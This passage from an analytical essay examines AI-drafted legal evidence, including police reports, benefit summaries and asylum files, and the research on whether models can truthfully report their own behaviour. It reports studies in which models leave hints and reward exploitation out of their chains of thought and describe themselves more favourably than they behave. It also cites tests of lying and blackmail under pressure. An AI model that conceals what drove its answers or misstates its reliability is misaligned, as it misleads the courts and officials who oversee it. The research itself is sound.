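The summary's most serious weakness is that the model examined only documents. The model's closest human equivalent is a doctor who reviews the file without seeing the patient. Mass Legal Services' *Browne v. Richardson* summarises a ruling that such a doctor's report could not by itself be substantial evidence, because it was "hearsay based on hearsay". The same appeals court later relaxed this position, and in 1991 allowed the weight of such reports to vary with the circumstances. An agency could use that flexibility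 to defend a model's summary. However, a claimant who subpoenaed the reviewing doctor could ask which pages she had read and why she discounted some of them.

The medical evidence about Perales shows how easily a summary could mislead. One specialist recorded "some chronic or past disturbance of function in the nerve supply" to certain leg muscles, but also signs that Perales was not making a full effort. An accurate summary could favour Perales by including only the nerve finding, or the agency by including only the signs of limited effort.

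The right to subpoena helps only claimants who know whom to ask for. Courts have also disagreed about whether the right is absolute. In a brief, the U.S. Department of Justice cites a Fourth Circuit ruling that claimants may request a subpoena but have no absolute right to one, and criticises the Fifth Circuit for holding that they do. Social Security rules require claimants to request a subpoena in writing at least ten business days before the hearing and to explain what the witness or document would prove. A claimant who learns at the hearing that a model wrote the summary has missed that deadline.

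Claimants have some protection when an agency relies on a report they had no chance to answer. In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare* (1979), the court found that the procedure had denied the claimant any chance to rebut a doctor's report that the hearing judge had relied on heavily. The same reasoning should apply to an undisclosed summary, although the claimant would first have to find out that it existed.

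### How Draft One writes a police report

Police reports also influence decisions that the evidence rules don't control. A federal judge will usually keep a police report from the jury if prosecutors offer it against the defendant. But except for the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to grand juries, arrest warrants, bail or sentencing. Prosecutors read the report when they decide whom to charge and what plea to offer.

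Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes police reports. The company claims the tool halves the time a report takes, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), an October article on departments in Michigan.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a report with the program. After a recording ends, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. The officer selects the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The program then suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can add them by typing or dictating. The model uses all this to write a narrative, with bracketed gaps where it lacks information. The officer fills the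 gaps, corrects the text and signs a statement that it matches his or her recollection.

The model does not process the video, according to a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The draft can therefore include a shout but not a silent shove, unless someone mentions the shove aloud or the officer adds it later. Axon advises officers to describe events aloud while recording. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", the draft may report that he did, although the audio contains only the officer's claim.

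Unrelated sounds can also end up in an AI-drafted report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a draft in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because the microphone had picked up a film playing in the background. Any officer would catch that mistake, but could much more easily miss a misheard address or a remark attributed to the wrong person.

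Some departments set Draft One to require a minimum amount of editing or to insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report. These checks give some assurance that the officer looked at the draft, but they don't measure whether officers catch plausible mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025), raises over-reliance on drafts as a concern. According to Axon's guide, an officer can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before having to sign anything. EFF found that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

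### What is lost without the first draft

Suppose a man keeps murmuring "yeah" while an officer talks to him, and the report states that he admitted owning a bag. EFF warns of this kind of misreading. The recording can show that he made no clear admission, but only the model's first draft can show whether the model misread the "yeah" or the officer added the admission. A model that misread it may make the same mistake in other people's reports, while an officer who added the admission gives the defence a reason to doubt the rest of his evidence.

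When EFF investigated, Axon's Draft One kept no drafts. An Axon product manager had told a panel that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Draft One writes the account and the officer, who is a witness, then adopts it, so the first version is the only evidence of what the officer changed. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft, but the comparison is weak because those officers write every version themselves.

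Keeping drafts would also let a department check a sample against the recordings and see how many of the tool's errors officers corrected. Without the drafts, the department can count only the errors that remain in final reports.

AI-assisted police reports can be difficult to find. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list which of their reports came from Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a notice on each such report and found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the product's name. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance.

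Axon seems to have changed the product since then. The May 2026 edition of its guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing functions, which suggests that departments can now keep first drafts.

### California's SB 524

Since January 1, 2026, section 13663 of the California Penal Code, added by SB 524, has required each state or local police agency to have a policy on reports written with AI. Under the policy, these reports must name every AI program used and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail identifying who used the AI and which recordings the AI processed.

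EFF, which supported the bill, welcomed the retained draft because it would let judges and defence lawyers easily see which parts the officer had written. It often will, but the way Draft One works leaves two gaps.

Section 13663 defines the first draft as the initial narrative that AI alone produced, but an officer can discard that draft, add details and generate another. An agency could therefore keep a version that the officer rejected and lose the one the officer edited. An earlier form of the bill would have prevented this by requiring agencies to keep every AI draft. The president of a police lobbying group told KVPR (2025), a public radio station, that the requirement would have burdened short-staffed departments and created broad liability. A narrower rule requiring agencies to keep the draft that the officer inserted into the report would have avoided most of the burden.

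The officer's notes may also be missing from the record. Axon stores only the fact that the officer typed or dictated extra detail, not the detail itself, and section 13663 does not require the agency to keep it. If a sentence in the first draft has no basis in the recording, it may have come from those notes or the model may have invented it, and nobody can then tell whether to label it supplied or inferred.

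Section 13663 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This is fair to officers, who should not have to answer for words they deleted. It probably prevents a defence lawyer from presenting the draft as the officer's earlier account, but the lawyer can still ask why the officer changed it. The section sets no penalty for a missing label and does not require courts to exclude an unlabelled report.

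### ChatGPT in the Chicago use-of-force reports

California's rule does not cover federal agents, whose reports were at issue in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025). Protesters, clergy and journalists had sued over agents' use of force during an immigration operation in and around Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois compared the agents' reports with body-camera footage and found the government's evidence not credible. One agent had written that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them just standing there when agents first used force.

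A footnote in the November 20, 2025 opinion describes footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then asking it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents create use-of-force reports this way, the practice further undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

The footnote documents one agent's request but does not trace any false sentence to ChatGPT. The request is still a clear example of giving a model too little to work from. A use-of-force report should explain what the agent saw and why force seemed necessary. If the agent's sentence and pictures left that out, ChatGPT could only omit it or make it up. The court learned of the request from body camera footage, not from anyone's disclosure.

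A government witness named Parra admitted basing much of his sworn declaration on use-of-force reports. If ChatGPT had drafted any of them, its wording could have reached the court as the evidence of someone who didn't know where it came from. Section 13663 might not have applied even in California, because it covers systems that draft from camera footage or an officer's dictated report, and a general chatbot given a typed sentence and some pictures may fit neither description.

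The opinion no longer has legal force. The appeals court had suspended the injunction the day before Ellis published her reasons, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, and the plaintiffs later asked to drop the case because the operation appeared to be over. The Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026) vacated the injunction in March because the case appeared moot and the order was too broad. The judges called the injunction's factual basis debatable, including the finding that no government witness was credible, and warned against reusing the findings without more detailed analysis. The footage of the agent's request is still evidence that the practice occurred, but lawyers should not cite the footnote as settled law.

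### Asylum and child protection files

The UK Home Office tested a tool that used a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Its evaluation, published in April 2025, found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Staff removed those summaries from the pilot. An asylum seeker's credibility can depend on whether two accounts of the same event match, so a wrong date in a summary could make a truthful person appear to have changed their story.

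In September 2024, the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection caseworker had used ChatGPT in drafting a report for the Children's Court. The report mentioned a doll as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys, although the father had allegedly used the doll for sexual purposes. The commissioner found that the report had downplayed the risk to the child, but that this had not changed the outcome. A busy reader had little reason to question the sentence about toys, because it sounded like good news, read smoothly and matched what such reports often contain.

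### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU regulates such systems before their output reaches a case file. The AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that help officials decide on benefits or asylum, evaluate evidence in criminal investigations, or help judges research facts and law. The supplier must design the system to log events automatically. It must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, how it measured that accuracy, and what could make the system less reliable. The agency using the system must keep the logs, follow the instructions, and have competent people oversee the system.

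A tool that only drafts police reports may fall outside these duties, because the Act's list of law enforcement uses does not mention report writing. The Act also exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. This exemption fits poorly when an official relies on a summary of an asylum interview instead of the transcript, though a supplier could argue that summarising the interview is only preparatory.

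The agency receives the accuracy figures, but the person whose case it decides does not. That person generally has a right to know that a high-risk system is helping to make the decision and, if the decision has serious effects, to ask what part the system played. There are exceptions for police uses.

Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses described here, until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on them should first check the timetable for the system in question.

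### What a person without a lawyer needs most

Perales had a lawyer, but his side didn't request a subpoena. A claimant without a lawyer is less likely to know they can request one. An agency should therefore provide the most useful information without waiting for a request.

Before the decision, the claimant most needs to know which passages a model wrote. A general notice that the agency "may use AI" doesn't help her find them. She also needs to see the page or recording each passage relies on next to that passage, because she can often recognise a mistake about her own life without understanding how the model works. The notice should give her this information in plain language, along with the deadline for objecting and the name of the official who checked the text and can correct it.

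The prompt, model version and settings matter less to her at this stage, but the agency should keep them, along with the first draft and any notes the official typed, until the deadline for appeals has passed. A lawyer or advice centre may need them later.

An error rate is more useful to the official than to the claimant. If 94 percent of an agency's summaries are accurate, an official who handles 50 cases a week should expect about three inaccurate ones and check accordingly. A claimant cannot learn from that figure whether her summary is one of the three, and it may discourage her from objecting. If the sentence "There is no objective evidence of nerve damage" cites the nerve test on page 212, she can check it against that page.

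## How much a model can truthfully say about itself

The claimant can check "There is no objective evidence of nerve damage" against page 212 of her file. Suppose the official also asks the model how often its summaries miss such findings, and it answers "rarely". Nothing in the file supports or contradicts that answer. It is useful only if the model has information about its own behavior that the official lacks.

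Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence similarly allows a lay witness to testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence that the witness has personal knowledge of it. A bus driver can describe a crash she saw but not one she read about. A language model produces fluent sentences about itself whether or not it has anything like personal knowledge, so experiments are needed to find out which sentences rest on such knowledge.

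### *Strangers to Themselves*

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) treats self-knowledge as a forecasting problem. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models did certain things in different situations, asked the models to predict those rates, and compared their predictions with ones that required no self-knowledge. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries: one for each of six small or mid-sized models, and two each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning mode on and off.

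In the evaluation of sycophancy, for example, a model answers questions in many academic subjects, and after each correct answer the user insists that a different one is right. The rate for a subject is how often the model then abandons its correct answer. The model's forecasting score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured ones. A correlation of +1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the predictions don't help identify which subjects have higher rates. The table gives the average correlations for three ways of asking.

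| Behaviour | "How often would you?", from a description | The same, with the exact test items | "How often would capable AI agents?", with the exact test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people differently by age, sex or race | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Answering correctly, by subject | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 |
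| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die to protect a goal | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| Average over all models and evaluations | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 |

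Models' direct descriptions of their habits were almost useless for predicting those habits. The average correlation was +0.04. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction would account for, which here is less than 1 percent. Some models gave the same answer for everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give way to pushback in any subject. When models could see the exact test items, the average correlation rose to +0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation.

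The most important control uses the same items but is about "capable AI agents in general" rather than the model itself. The improvement was just as large, at +0.28 (the difference from +0.24 is within the margin of error). So the improvement came from reading the items and knowing how AI assistants tend to behave.

Models' answers to the general question show little sign of drawing on self-knowledge. If they did, a model's answers should fit its own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour, but the fit was +0.27 for its own and +0.25 for the others'. Other models' answers about *themselves* also predicted a model's behaviour better, on average, than its own answers did, at +0.35. The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured rates, which used no self-reports and reached +0.53.

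The two airline rows may be an exception, because the question about "you" did better there than the general one. They are also among the evaluations where models differ most from one another, so self-knowledge would be easiest to detect there. But each model had only seven airline situations to rank, so gaps of this size could easily be noise.

The one consistent effect of naming the model in the question was that models described themselves more favorably. Across six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the evaluation with the forbidden tool, direct self-reports were 42 percentage points below the measured rates. On accuracy, where a high score is good, models credited themselves with higher scores.

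Frontier models' direct self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest gain. Where the larger models' self-reports did improve, their predictions of other models improved equally.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several limits, including that the evaluations are public, so a model may recognise one and behave better than it would in use. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left nothing to rank. The experiments used only the lowest reasoning setting and could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. For some behaviours, there was also little to know about a particular model that wasn't true of the others. Models are mostly weak in the same subjects, for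 example, so a poor forecast of accuracy by subject is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than a poor forecast of bias.

A questionnaire gave much the same result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers barely correlated with human ratings of what they wrote (0.09 on average), though wordiness was a partial exception (0.40). On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated much more strongly with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). One model's good opinion of another may therefore not be independent corroboration of the other's self-report.

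Neither experiment tested Copilot, but based on these results, the court in *Weber* would probably have learned as much about Copilot's reliability by asking a rival chatbot about AI assistants in general. The rival's answer might also have been less favorable than Copilot's "You bet".

### Whether an explanation matches what happened

An official is more likely to ask why the model wrote a particular sentence than how it behaves in general. Many current models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

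To test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. In a related experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

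Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, which a keyword count cannot show, since a final answer may leave out the hint only because it is shorter. Whatever the reason, this gap matters more for evidence than the variation in rates, because someone who receives only a printout of the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

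In a real dispute, the hint might be a tenant's remark that her landlord is obviously liable, which at least appears in her prompt. A hint is harder to spot in a file that the model retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and examined the answers that were tailored to those clues. For all 15 models, the chain of thought mentioned the decision to tailor the answer less often when the clue came from a retrieved document than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The decision was also mentioned less often when models had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. If a benefits agency's tool retrieves an email in which a supervisor complains about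 generous decisions, the model's account of how it wrote its summary may therefore not mention that the email influenced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so the omission doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. A detective who follows up an anonymous tip and finds fingerprints can describe the fingerprints accurately without mentioning the tip. But a defence lawyer would still want to know about the tip. Likewise, if a model's answer followed its user's suggestion, the opposing party would want to know about the suggestion.

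Hint tests also become less useful as models get harder to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second AI model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *a* is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *b* the share with it, the score is

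(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If explanations raise correct predictions from 70 to 80 percent, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of one third. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also did better than those other models wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage is small, but it is good evidence that explanations contain some information about the particular model that wrote them.

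The failures could still matter a great deal in a single case. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next decision wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The experiments covered choices between two options, mostly about people described by a short list of facts, so the scores may not carry over to a long summary of a medical file.

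These results are compatible with *Strangers to Themselves*. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation producing a response contains what determines that response, but that no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A model may therefore have some access to why it gave an answer but almost none to how often it gets such answers wrong. A court can best use the model's explanation as a prediction to test. If the explanation is that a doctor's note received little weight because it was old, the other side can change the date and run the summary again.

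Developers could help by publishing such tests. But Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no leading developer reports a full set, even as the newest models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

### Detecting planted concepts

The best evidence that models have some access to their own internal states comes from experiments that change those states directly. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern associated with bread. Lindsey then added such patterns to the activations while the model processed an unrelated prompt that asked whether it detected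 an "injected thought" and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, at the best strength and location for the injection. A detection counted only if the model reported it before the concept appeared in its output, so the model could not have inferred the concept from its own words. Production models reported no detections in 100 trials without an injection. These results are hard to explain as guessing. But Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The model failed in most trials, sometimes while showing obvious signs of the injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

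In another of these experiments, Lindsey asked the model a question closer to one a lawyer might ask. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word, which was false because Lindsey had put it there. So the model's answer depended on its earlier internal states as well as the visible text. This gives some reason to ask for an explanation within the original conversation, because a new conversation would not contain those states.

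Later work has confirmed that models detect something when a concept is injected, but it also found that they rarely identify the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of usable trials at the best location, but correct identifications never exceeded 13.9 percent at any location. When it named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Under some injections, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. The model seems to have noticed that something was wrong and then invented the details.

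Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even detect injections. They added trials in which they pushed a model toward a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported this prompting as injection, despite instructions to tell the two apart. The models may therefore detect that their state is unusual without distinguishing tampering from an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for self-monitoring is insufficient.

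Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, disagree with part of this. They argue that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change itself. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and three small models had to use the first token of their answer to name the position. The models were right 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The researchers also identified small groups of components that affected whether a model reported a change and which position it named. But they had first selected the concepts that each model located best, and the results depended heavily on how they labelled the positions. With one set of labels, a Llama model reported a change in 87 percent of the trials without one.

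Training also affects whether a model can detect a planted pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open models lack this ability before the later stages of training, and other researchers have raised detection to 95.5 percent with a little extra training. Future models may well be better at this. But explaining why a medical summary left out page 212 is a very different task, and nobody has shown that a model can reliably do it by introspection.

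Researchers can also examine a model's activations without asking the model about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language. A court would have to assess such a description as the output of a forensic tool, but it could at least question the person who ran the tool about its error rate.

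### Three groups of statements

Whether a model's statement about itself is useful depends on where the information could have come from. The table sorts some statements that might accompany an investment figure like the one in *Weber*.

| Group | Possible statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | "I used the fund company's page of monthly returns." | Look for the page in the log |
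| In the conversation | "I assumed that dividends were reinvested and ignored tax." | Read the prompt and the calculation |
| In the conversation | "I did not check the total with a second calculation." | Look for a second calculation in the log |
| Repeated from the developer or deployer | "I am the March 2026 version." | Ask the deployer for its records |
| Repeated from the developer or deployer | "My training data ends in January 2026." | Read the developer's documentation |
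| Repeated from the developer or deployer | "This product got 31 of 500 similar calculations wrong." | Question whoever ran the test |
| No basis in self-knowledge | "I am unbiased." | Change the person's age, sex or race and compare the answers |
| No basis in self-knowledge | "I am reliable enough for use in court." | Ask for a validation study, and leave the ruling to the judge |

**In the conversation.** A model can report its sources, its assumptions and the steps it didn't check without introspection, because the text it needs is in its context, which contains its input and what it has written so far. Anyone with the complete log could write the same list, but the user often sees only the answer. The model should write the list in the original conversation, while the retrieved pages and program results are still in its context.

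A model's statements about what it did can be false, but a reader can catch the error by checking the log. If an answer includes "I double-checked the total" and the log contains no second calculation, the reader should give the claim no weight. The model might have done some arithmetic internally, but its account of that would be poor evidence because models can misdescribe how they calculate, as Lindsey notes.

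The model should also list the sources it read without claiming to know which of them determined the answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes experiments in which models that process images and text predicted how their answers would change if they received a withheld input. In a check of two models with four alternative wordings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons. "I read pages 1 to 600" is therefore a safer statement than "page 212 made no difference". The official can test the claim about page 212 by removing that page and rerunning the summary.

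A model cannot observe some facts about itself from inside a conversation, but it can repeat them if its developer or deployer has supplied them. Lindsey gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to, without having inspected its own structure.

When a model repeats a fact about its reliability that someone else supplied, the wording should name who supplied it and when, as in "according to the deployer's test of March 2026". "I am wrong about 6 percent of the time" sounds like the model's own observation. The deployer also has to update the text whenever it changes the model, or the model will report the old version's error rate as its own.

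A model with access to a record of its own past behaviour could make more detailed statements of this kind, but it would not be the best interpreter of that record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured history, the models' predictions reached +0.19, while those of a separate model with the same history reached +0.28. A court that wants the error rate should therefore ask for the record itself.

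A model's self-knowledge gives it no basis for saying "I am unbiased," which is a claim about many answers to many people. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' direct predictions of how they would treat different demographic groups had a correlation of −0.11 with what they did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found systematic biases that models did not mention in their reasoning, even with ordinary prompts and no planted hints. A model that has treated two applicants differently may therefore give each a plausible explanation that leaves out the difference.

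The claim "I am reliable in court" has the same weakness, and it also depends on a legal standard that the judge has to apply. Promises about conduct, such as "I would have told you if a page was missing", belong in the same category. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that "I would not" should not reassure anyone. A deployer can test the promise about missing pages by removing a page and checking whether the model reports that it is missing.

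If nobody has tested the product, a warning about language models in general is more honest than a claim about this one, provided the warning cites a published test. For example, the model could say that language models often misread scanned tables. The model has no more specific information about itself, and a general warning avoids the bias toward describing itself favorably.

A confidence estimate such as "I am 80 percent sure of this total" can be useful even if the model does not understand how it arrived at the number, as long as someone has checked many such estimates against the correct answers.

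## Stating confidence as a number that can be checked

When a model says "I am 80 percent sure," about 20 in 100 such answers should be wrong, and a tester can count the mistakes to check. Copilot's "You bet" in *Weber* could never be proved wrong, because it doesn't imply any particular error rate.

Suppose a deployer asks a model 200 questions about investment returns and has it state its confidence in each answer. A tester then looks up the true figures and groups the answers by stated confidence. The results in the table are invented.

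| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points too high |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | None |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points too low |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. If group *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *N* answers, *c*ₘ is its average stated confidence and *a*ₘ is the share that are right, then

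ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.08. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all 200 answers were in one group, the average stated confidence would be 76 percent and the share right would be 72 percent. The ECE would then be only 0.04, because the overconfidence at the top of the table would partly cancel the underconfidence at the bottom. Anyone who quotes an ECE should therefore also state how the answers were grouped.

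The Brier score needs no groups. If *p*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

Brier = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer given at 90 percent confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over the whole table is 0.206, and lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

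*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The model's stated number affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Stating 90 percent for answers that are right 78 percent of the time adds a penalty of 0.12², or about 0.014, per answer.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose a second model gives the same 200 answers but states 72 percent for every one. Since 144 of the 200 are right, its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.202, also slightly better than the first model's. Yet someone who has time to check only 50 answers can't use its numbers to find the wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes this point with a model that always states 70 percent.

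Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.59, and the second's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Bad calibration is also easier to repair. The deployer can display 78 percent whenever the first model states 90, and 60 percent whenever it states 50, which lowers the Brier score to 0.197. Converting the numbers this way doesn't help with the second model, because it always states the same one.

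A deployer should therefore report both calibration and discrimination, but model developers rarely publish even calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a number is to ask the model for one, either along with the answer or in a second request that quotes the answer and asks how likely it is to be true. This works with any chatbot, but the reply is more generated text and may not match the other information the model has about the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence the models state is almost unrelated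 to that signal.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Some wrong answers received near-zero confidence when attributed to the user and as high as 60 percent when attributed to the model. A deployer that uses a second request to ask for the model's confidence might get a more accurate number by presenting the answer as someone else's.

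Another source is the token probabilities that the model computes as it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 95 percent each give 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which in this case is 95 percent. Either way, the result measures how likely the wording is. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer even though the model divides its probability between them.

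Reasoning can also make token probabilities misleading. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next C is almost certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off and on. A higher token probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong answer with it on. For long answers, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the ECE of raw token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Many companies do not release these probabilities, so an opponent often couldn't check them.

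The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how many replies match. It needs no special access, but each extra reply costs money, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies match.

### The September 2026 comparison

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model how confident it is with sampling more replies and checking whether they agree. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with published answers, and dropped one question whose answer is disputed. For each answer, they recorded the confidence the model stated with it, the confidence it stated in reply to a second request, and how many of three further replies agreed with the answer.

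| Method | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking along with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Asking in a second request | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement among three more replies | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |

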